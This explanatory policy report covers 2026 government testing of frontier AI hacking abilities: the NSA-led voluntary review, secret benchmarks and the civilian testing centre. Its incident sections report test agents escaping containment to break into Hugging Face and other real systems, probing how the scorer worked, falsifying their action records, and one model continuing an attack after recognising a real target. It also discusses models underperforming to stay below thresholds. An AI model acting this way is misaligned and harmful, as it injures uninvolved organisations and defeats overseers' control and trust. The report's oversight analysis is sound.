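A legal right of access would matter most when a developer refused to cooperate or offered only the public version with its safeguards switched on. It would matter less for tests like those of Mythos Preview, where Anthropic had agreed to take part. An agency with that right would still need skilled staff and practice networks to use it, and the EU AI Office has had trouble hiring specialists.

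## From June 2026: the voluntary American review and the agencies behind it

The United States also chose voluntary testing in 2026, but gave the leading role to an intelligence agency. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a review of how well the most advanced AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and helps protect the government's secret networks, decides which models qualify.

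The White House had called off a signing in May. According to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), the May draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and the signed order cut this to 30. The site cites the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as explaining that the longer period raised concerns about American competitiveness with China.

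### How the order works

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and a voluntary framework for companies. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, shared the work. A developer that takes part goes through four steps:

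1. It asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model with the classified benchmark. The NSA director decides whether it qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
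4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access to help secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be much earlier than any public release. This matters for models like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations but not to the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and stay within the order's terms.

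The order does not say what should happen after the review. Officials don't have to publish their findings, though they share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The developer doesn't have to delay the release or change the model. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge the NSA's decision.

The NSA compares a model with its own secret threshold, whereas OpenAI compares the same model with the definition of Critical in its safety framework, so the NSA's decision also does not verify a developer's threshold claim. A model could cross one threshold but not the other without either judgment being wrong. The NSA's tests might still produce evidence against a developer's claim, but the order does not require anyone to compare the results with the claim.

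Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked, required companies to report the tests they had run. The new order lets the government run its own tests, but only if the company agrees. Under one clause, nothing in the section on advanced models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials would need other legal authority for a compulsory review, such as the American AI Security Act, a bill proposed later in the year.

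The clause doesn't limit the government's other powers. In June the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer knows that officials can also force it to act. The law firm Ropes & Gray also expects indirect pressure, because voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the standard for judging every company. Firms that stay out may hurt their reputations.

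The order also covers defence against cyberattacks. CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury is to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and prioritises patches. The order provides no new money for these measures, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

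### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline and were discussing next steps with companies, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). White House staff went through it with the industry on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies present, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), and *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft.

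Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. A reported agreement is weaker than a signed commitment, and the public doesn't know what each company promised. Reports differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites unnamed sources who said that those three and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the meeting. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

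The White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

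What the public knows of the terms comes mainly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives these details:

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
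- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- "Employees" have limited access to the model during the 30 days.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

This description of a covered model differs from the order's. The order has a cyber threshold, while "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. The order also doesn't exclude open models. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether these conditions add to the NSA's threshold or partly replace it.

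Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. The government would then test something similar to the final product, but the developer would have little time to fix what the testers found and might already have used the model internally for weeks or months. A nearly finished model may also refuse hacking requests, and neither the order nor the reported terms mention a version with minimal refusals.

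The limit on employees could partly address the risks of internal use, depending on whose employees it covers, which Axios does not say. Nolan thinks it probably covers the developer's own staff. In that case, a company that volunteered would largely stop using its new model for up to a month. But if the limit applies only to the copy in the secure environment, staff could keep using the company's own copy.

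Excluding open models leaves out the Chinese releases that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most. The government can test those models after publication without the developer's permission, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3, but it loses the chance to test them beforehand, and nobody can recall published weights. Some developers of open models worry instead that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

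People with opposing views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on advanced AI, objected to the security agencies' role and said a civilian agency should handle oversight.

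These August reports don't name any model that the NSA had designated. The order doesn't require the government to announce its decisions, so the NSA could designate a model without the public knowing.

### Reasons to keep the benchmark secret

The best argument for keeping tests secret is that developers can train their models on published ones. This can also happen by accident when solutions spread online. UK AISI reduced that risk in 2024 by writing most of its exercises privately.

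A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests so that it stays below the threshold. Developers have less reason to do this while the review is voluntary, because they can avoid designation by not taking part. The danger would be greater if the review became mandatory.

Attackers might also learn from a published benchmark. Realistic tests could contain working exploits, unpatched flaws or details of how government networks detect intruders. A foreign intelligence service might be able to infer from the threshold alone which attacks the NSA considers hard to stop.

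These arguments justify hiding the test problems, their solutions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not everything else. The NSA could publish the number of attempts, the token limit and the success rates, as UK AISI did for Mythos Preview, although it might need to leave out more than AISI did.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In 2024 a faulty programming tool lowered some models' scores in the British tests. Outsiders know this because the government testers reported it. If the NSA's software had a similar fault, few people outside the government could discover it. Concerns about models being trained on the test also don't explain why the White House withheld the framework's terms, such as how long staff lose access to a model or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

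Secrecy is a problem for developers too. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards. A company can reduce the uncertainty by asking the government about a model while it is still in development. Foreign developers may be reluctant to ask, because they would be giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

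### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects to the NSA director's double role. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu argues that the director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a technical flaw, nobody outside the process can catch it.

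The order is slightly ambiguous about what the NSA director decides. It tells officials to determine the threshold and then says that "such a determination" belongs to the director. This could mean the threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. Liu reads it as both. The director must consult other officials, which gives them a chance to object, but the order doesn't require them to run their own tests. Without those tests, they might have no evidence to challenge the NSA's result.

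Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are organisations that universities and non-profits run for government sponsors. She names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory
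- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

A centre would assess the model, and federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work similarly when it approves cloud computing services through its FedRAMP programme.

The centres have a clear advantage over evaluators that developers hire, because they don't depend on the developers' money and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Liu concludes that the centres have no stake in whether a model receives the designation. They also have secure facilities, so the benchmark could stay classified.

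The centres' independence from the government is less certain. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, but a centre may hesitate to criticise an agency it expects to work for again. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would also choose the assessors. Requiring that Congress receive each centre's findings, including any disagreement with the NSA, would make the findings harder for officials to ignore.

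Liu concedes that another assessor would need more time and resources. She considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, technical staff and suitable facilities. Time may be the harder problem, because the government has at most 30 days with a model. The assessor would have to work alongside the NSA or use up part of that period. Experience in cybersecurity also doesn't guarantee skill in elicitation, and a team new to a model might underestimate its capabilities.

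Her second proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Early access to a powerful model could help a bank or utility find its own flaws before attackers do. It could also give a company an advantage over its competitors, so those left out have good reason to want to know how the government chose. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

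### The civilian testing centre

The American government already had a civilian body for testing models. The US AI Safety Institute, which helped test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISSI, but the officials in charge of the benchmark and framework must consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, CAISSI's parent institute.

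CAISSI is small and has no permanent leader. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) puts its annual budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISSI's acting director.

Thorough testing could use up this budget quickly. Showing that a success rate is below 1% takes 299 runs, all of them failures, and at Anthropic's partner prices for Mythos Preview those runs would cost at least 7% of the budget. Developers may let government testers use their models for free, but CAISSI would still have to pay for staff, secure computers and new test problems.

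The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The early testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service. The centre therefore published reports by its own choice and with its superiors' support. CAISI may still be testing models and giving the results to developers or other officials, but the public cannot judge that work. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing.

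Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear that the president's aides could alter or soften findings that would embarrass technology companies. The AP did not report either former official saying that this had happened.

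Others see an advantage in the new arrangement, because a centre close to the president might gain influence and a larger budget. This is plausible, since CAISI cannot force companies to cooperate, and a developer may be less willing to refuse a request the president supports. White House backing could also win the centre a role in the NSA's review. But the centre would then depend more heavily on an administration that wants American companies to dominate AI, and officials might give it money on the understanding that it would avoid awkward findings.

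UK AISI has published uncomfortable findings from inside a government department, so distance from ministers is not the only protection against political pressure. If CAISSI regularly published its methods and results, outsiders would have some way to notice such pressure, and an informal reporting line would be less worrying.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy. He pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Toh thinks this approach neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There are good reasons to involve security agencies when the concern is hacking, since they know more than the Commerce Department about real attacks, but they are less used to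 explaining their decisions in public.

### The survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed people with national security experience about AI between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, 87% of whom were working or had worked for the US government. Their median government career was ten years. The survey had more than 70 questions on military uses, the future of AI and government policy, and those who completed it could receive $150.

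The headline of the main press account of the survey, *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026), went further than the evidence. The survey gives no percentage for how many respondents held that view or how many worried that companies were gaining too much influence over policy. Both points come from optional written answers about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI.

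| Subject | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gaps in defending against AI threats | Main sample | Speed of response 59%, legal and regulatory frameworks 48%, public-private coordination 38% |
| Usefulness of model testing against catastrophic risks | Main sample | 74% gave it four or five out of five |
| Best way to regulate AI cyber risks | 42 people in an optional section | Federal baseline with sector rules 36%, sector standards 31%, federal rules across sectors 26% |
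| Government's ability to verify AI systems | Optional written answers | No percentage |
| Industry influence over policy | Optional written answers | No percentage |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe "a further cluster" of respondents who said that the government lacked independent ways to test AI systems. Some wrote about officials who couldn't verify how a system would behave before using it for military work. Checking a developer's threshold claim is a related but different task, because a cyber evaluator needs to know the worst attack a model can carry out, not whether it does a job reliably, such as reading satellite images, as an army might.

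Respondents wrote that officials without technical knowledge depended on companies to explain the technology. One worried that companies could use this dependence to shape policies that "prioritize profit over the public interest". The researchers call this a risk of "policy capture". The survey did not test whether companies had captured any particular decision.

The chapter's opening summary lists the concern about testing as an area of consensus, and the report's foreword refers to "agreement", but the detailed finding refers only to a cluster. The researchers used a language model to help identify themes in the written answers, then read the full text themselves. The report gives no count, so a reader can't tell whether ten people or sixty raised the concern. The figure for model testing is also inconsistent, at 74% in the detailed finding and 79% in the summary.

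Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The sample was not random, and they acknowledge that it probably includes too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue. A larger sample doesn't correct for who received an invitation or chose to reply, although the foreword suggests that the number of respondents helped prevent bias. The figures therefore can't show what share of American national security officials holds any of these views, and a margin of error would be misleading.

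The cyber results need particular care because they come from 42 people, each of whom accounts for more than two percentage points. The combined federal and sector approach led sector standards 36% to 31%, a difference of two people. The finding that 93% wanted some kind of regulatory standard is clearer, but it comes from people who chose to answer the cyber section of a long survey about AI risks.

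The Future of Life Institute, which has called for stricter reporting by AI companies, supported the survey. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters don't determine its conclusions. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have felt more pressure to give respectable answers. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

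The survey's timing also means that its answers can't show whether practitioners think the NSA's review has improved the government's ability to check developers' claims. Trump signed the order about halfway through the survey, so some people answered before the review existed, and everyone answered before officials completed the framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* cautions that the survey also closed just before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

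## July to October 2026: tests that reached real systems

The survey of national security practitioners closed on 15 July 2026. The next day Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and within a week OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from one of its hacking tests. Anthropic and UK AISI soon reported that their tests had reached outsiders too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by agents in training or tests between July and October. The disclosures came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

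Testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so only the barriers around the test keep the model away from real systems. If those barriers fail, the model can target people who never agreed to take part. Those people may depend on the tester to notice the failure and admit it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to attack software through a particular flaw. It ran many agents at once, in isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the open internet. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

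| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other messages on an internal service, and some reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the compromised service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
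| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own network. |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and outside investigators publish theirs. |

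The agents downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. Hugging Face stopped them before OpenAI got in touch. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) criticised the company for missing or failing to act on earlier signs. OpenAI conceded that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. On 6 July it had told the maker of the affected software about a flaw, but it did not describe the earlier events publicly until August. Voluntary disclosure hardly worked until there was a victim, after which it worked quickly.

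OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the incident implied the abilities seen in UK AISI's simulated networks "do apply in real-world settings". Those simulations had no defenders, while Hugging Face had a security team that detected and shut out the agents, but only after they had got in. However, hundreds of agents worked together, and they used credentials that people had left exposed online. One such break-in doesn't show how well a single agent would do against many hardened targets.

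### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the three began with about 285 transcripts chosen by OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

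OpenAI limited the investigation in several ways:

- It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events in May and the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own network.
- The agreed questions left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and how well OpenAI had responded.
- The investigators couldn't run the main research model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.
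- They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts of the models' reasoning.

METR kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so in the text, and said that OpenAI had not. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

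Even on these terms, the investigation changed the public account of why the models attacked. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

The investigators had too much evidence to read in full, which weakened their findings. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. METR found errors in that analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the record of their actions, though every case METR found was a small experiment.

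METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. METR also wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The August investigators could do neither with the main model, so they could describe what the agents did but not establish how training had produced the behaviour.

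### Anthropic's review and the fault at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it stopped all cyber tests that day. By 24 July it had found six in which a model had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, dates the earliest to April.

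Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who spot-checked 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and so would probably have concluded that nothing had gone wrong.

The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside evaluator that also tested Astra, had left the environments connected. Three models behaved differently when they came across real systems:

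- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly decided that it wasn't.
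- An internal research model broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. That description fits how the models got online, but it is less accurate for what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised a real target. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so the break-ins provide little evidence about whether any of them had reached a high cyber threshold.

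A commentary in SC Media reports that an OpenAI model, also being tested in Irregular's environment, attacked a real website after a fictional target's name matched the site's address. Irregular said that its customers' disclosures all traced back to one issue in one evaluation scenario. Anthropic, however, said that its three incidents involved different fictional scenarios. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Irregular meant a set-up that those scenarios shared. Irregular fixed the fault and notified those affected.

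If two developers use the same evaluator, one fault could affect both sets of test results. A government that receives both sets might still treat them as separate evidence.

### The British institute's own incident

UK AISI's agents began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. UK AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the 122 runs.

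Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the runs involved seven models and that 17 of the actions came from Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent made sustained and possibly deceptive approaches to a software maintainer, who rejected the code it offered. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report* on 5 August, the institute says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

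Anthropic had not known that its models were online, but UK AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had disabled some of the developers' safeguards and had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

UK AISI's rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs) is far higher than Anthropic's, but UK AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

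### How long those affected waited

OpenAI's agents also accessed the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar.

| Affected party | Access | Developer found out | Affected party told | Delay after developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
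| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Less than a day |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | At least 3 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | 10 to 40 days |

At least 44 of the 84 days in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI knew about the access. Better monitoring could have shortened that period. The remaining delay is harder to excuse, because the Australian government could not investigate or secure the portal without knowing that agents had entered it.

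For its earliest cases, Anthropic's total delay was at least as long as OpenAI's in the Medicare case. Anthropic took months to notice the break-ins but sent notices three days after finding them. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened those months. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had detected the intrusion. In two later cases reported by TechRadar, Anthropic took 72 days to notice that a model had sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

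California's incident rules would not usually have covered break-ins that hurt nobody. A federal law passed in 2022 will require critical infrastructure organisations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) says the White House was still reviewing the law's final rule on 11 November. Even when the rule takes effect, an organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion will have nothing to report unless the tester tells it.

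### The October incident practices

On 16 October the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order requires agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

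An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set to define the task or keep humans in control. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but posed an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

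The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets the definition of an incident. The cases at Anthropic and UK AISI are less clear, because the testers had asked for an attack and had not fully explained where it should stop. Those cases probably meet it too, because the definition includes the word "implicit" and the testers plainly did not want their agents to attack strangers.

The definition of a near miss would be most useful for events like those in May, when one agent tried and failed to get around OpenAI's block on internet access. If companies reported such attempts, officials could warn other testers before anyone outside was hurt. The definition of an incident excludes cases where an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions. TechRadar objects because the victim suffers the same harm.

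The National Law Review summarises the later practices. Testers should keep time-stamped logs that agents can't alter, and have humans and models from another family check the key facts. They should restart only after verifying that their barriers work. They should tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it only passed through them to reach another target. After meeting any legal duty to report, they should voluntarily share incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA.

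All ten practices are voluntary, so a developer faces no penalty under them for waiting 84 days. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If that happens, an injured company could cite the practices in court, but a judge would decide how much they mattered.

### What each added tester needs

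If a government wants more outside checks on threshold claims, models will run with few safeguards in more places. Every tester therefore needs a secure facility, and has to check its connections before each test and monitor them during it. Anthropic said both the checks and the monitoring could have helped prevent its incidents. Sealing off a test makes it less realistic, which matters when the test is meant to show whether a model can attack live systems. Using a few well-protected sites would limit the number of barriers that can fail, but different evaluators should build and check the tests there so that one evaluator's mistake doesn't affect every test.

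Testers also need records that let someone recheck a run months later. SC Media proposes a dated record of each run's environment, actual internet access, permitted targets, model and safeguards. A client could then ask whether a fault found in someone else's test had also affected its own test. Anthropic could do its review only because it had kept its transcripts.

Rechecking also guards against wrong claims about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to attack through the intended flaw. A model's failures on those programs are no evidence that it lacks ability, and a developer that counted them towards a claim of "not reached" would understate the danger. A success is also no evidence of the ability being tested if the model left the exercise and found the answer elsewhere.

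Evaluators should also be required to report their own failures to the people affected, to every developer whose runs used the faulty environment, and to a public body. Without that requirement, an evaluator that admits a mistake may lose clients to a competitor that keeps quiet. California's new registry of auditors probably won't cover companies that only test what models can do. Government testers should face the same requirement. UK AISI published its failure within about a week, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't require officials to publish anything about the NSA's tests, so the public might never hear of a similar accident in those tests.

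## August and September 2026: OpenAI's claim that Astra is Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said for the first time that Astra might be Critical. This was 17 days after it disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an attack in which Astra took no part. According to OpenAI, internal tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and hacking. The night before the announcement, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level.

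OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. It also said it would work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test the model, but didn't name any.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The company said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It released Astra two days later and set out its evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

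OpenAI restricted what most customers could do with the model. In its tests of whether the model will build a working demonstration of an exploit, the standard version completed 2.4% of the tasks, while the version with Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders, completed 92%. At launch, OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to open Daybreak Blue to more defenders later.

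### Which public bodies had information or access

No American law required OpenAI to tell the White House about the delay, or to tell any agency promptly that it considered Astra Critical. OpenAI had duties to regulators in California and Europe, but claiming that a model has crossed a capability threshold does not trigger them.

| Public body | What OpenAI gave or owed it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
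| UK AISI | A version of Astra to test before release | Voluntary cooperation |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from using models internally | SB 53 |
| EU AI Office | A model report by the time Astra went on the European market | AI Act, through the code that OpenAI signed |
| CAISSI and the NSA | Nothing compulsory | Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary |

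The Californian and European documents are confidential, so the public can't tell what OpenAI wrote in them or when it sent them.

UK AISI tested Astra early enough for OpenAI to include some of the results in the system card. But AISI ran short of time and could not finish testing how well people can monitor the model when it works as an agent. The service it used also left out up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning in long simulated cyber runs. Without those summaries, testers have a harder time telling why a model failed.

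British access also depends on the American government. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reports that the White House banned British access to the latest models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, then reversed the ban in the autumn after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* confirms that the institute again receives major American models before release.

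OpenAI's account of its cyber tests names one outside evaluator, Irregular, and includes no result from CAISSI or the NSA. Either agency may have tested Astra without publishing the results. The release came 27 days after OpenAI's first statement, less than the 30 days of access that the American review allows.

### The automated tests and contamination

OpenAI used six automated cyber tests, four public and two internal. It had retired the tests it used for the High threshold because models had become too good at them.

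Astra's most eye-catching result was a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty source code, a short description, the later fix and debugging tools, and has five attempts. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as reading memory it should not be able to read, and full credit if any attempt ends with the model running code of its choice. Astra's perfect score therefore means that it succeeded at least once on every task, though some attempts may have failed.

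OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this score. A test is contaminated when its problems or answers appear in a model's training data, so the score partly measures memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, then recalled a different V8 flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used it to run its own code. Even without contamination, the score would be weak evidence of Astra's ability with zero-days, because all 41 flaws were already public and Astra could see the fix for each.

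OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. This is much better evidence than the perfect score, since Astra is very unlikely to have memorised flaws that the software's maker did not know about. But all 20 flaws are in one program, so the result doesn't show how Astra would do against other kinds of software.

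SRE-Bench, one of two broader tests, measures how well a model can work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. With four attempts at each of 262 problems, Astra fully solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs are private, so the models are unlikely to have seen the problems in training, but there are only 19 programs, so many of the problems resemble one another.

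The other, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges involving software that isolates programs, reads files or filters network traffic. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI notes that its own systems surround this kind of software with other barriers, so breaking one component would not be enough to get out.

### The expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system

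The most important evidence comes from attacks that OpenAI's security experts supervised in a laboratory. The experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find unknown flaws and take control. They watched for safety problems and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 helper agents.

After 29 hours, Astra had combined several zero-days into a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

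In the second exercise, Astra attacked the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours it had built an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. This kind of attack only works for someone who can already run programs on the computer, so a hacker breaking in from outside would also need another flaw, such as one in a browser.

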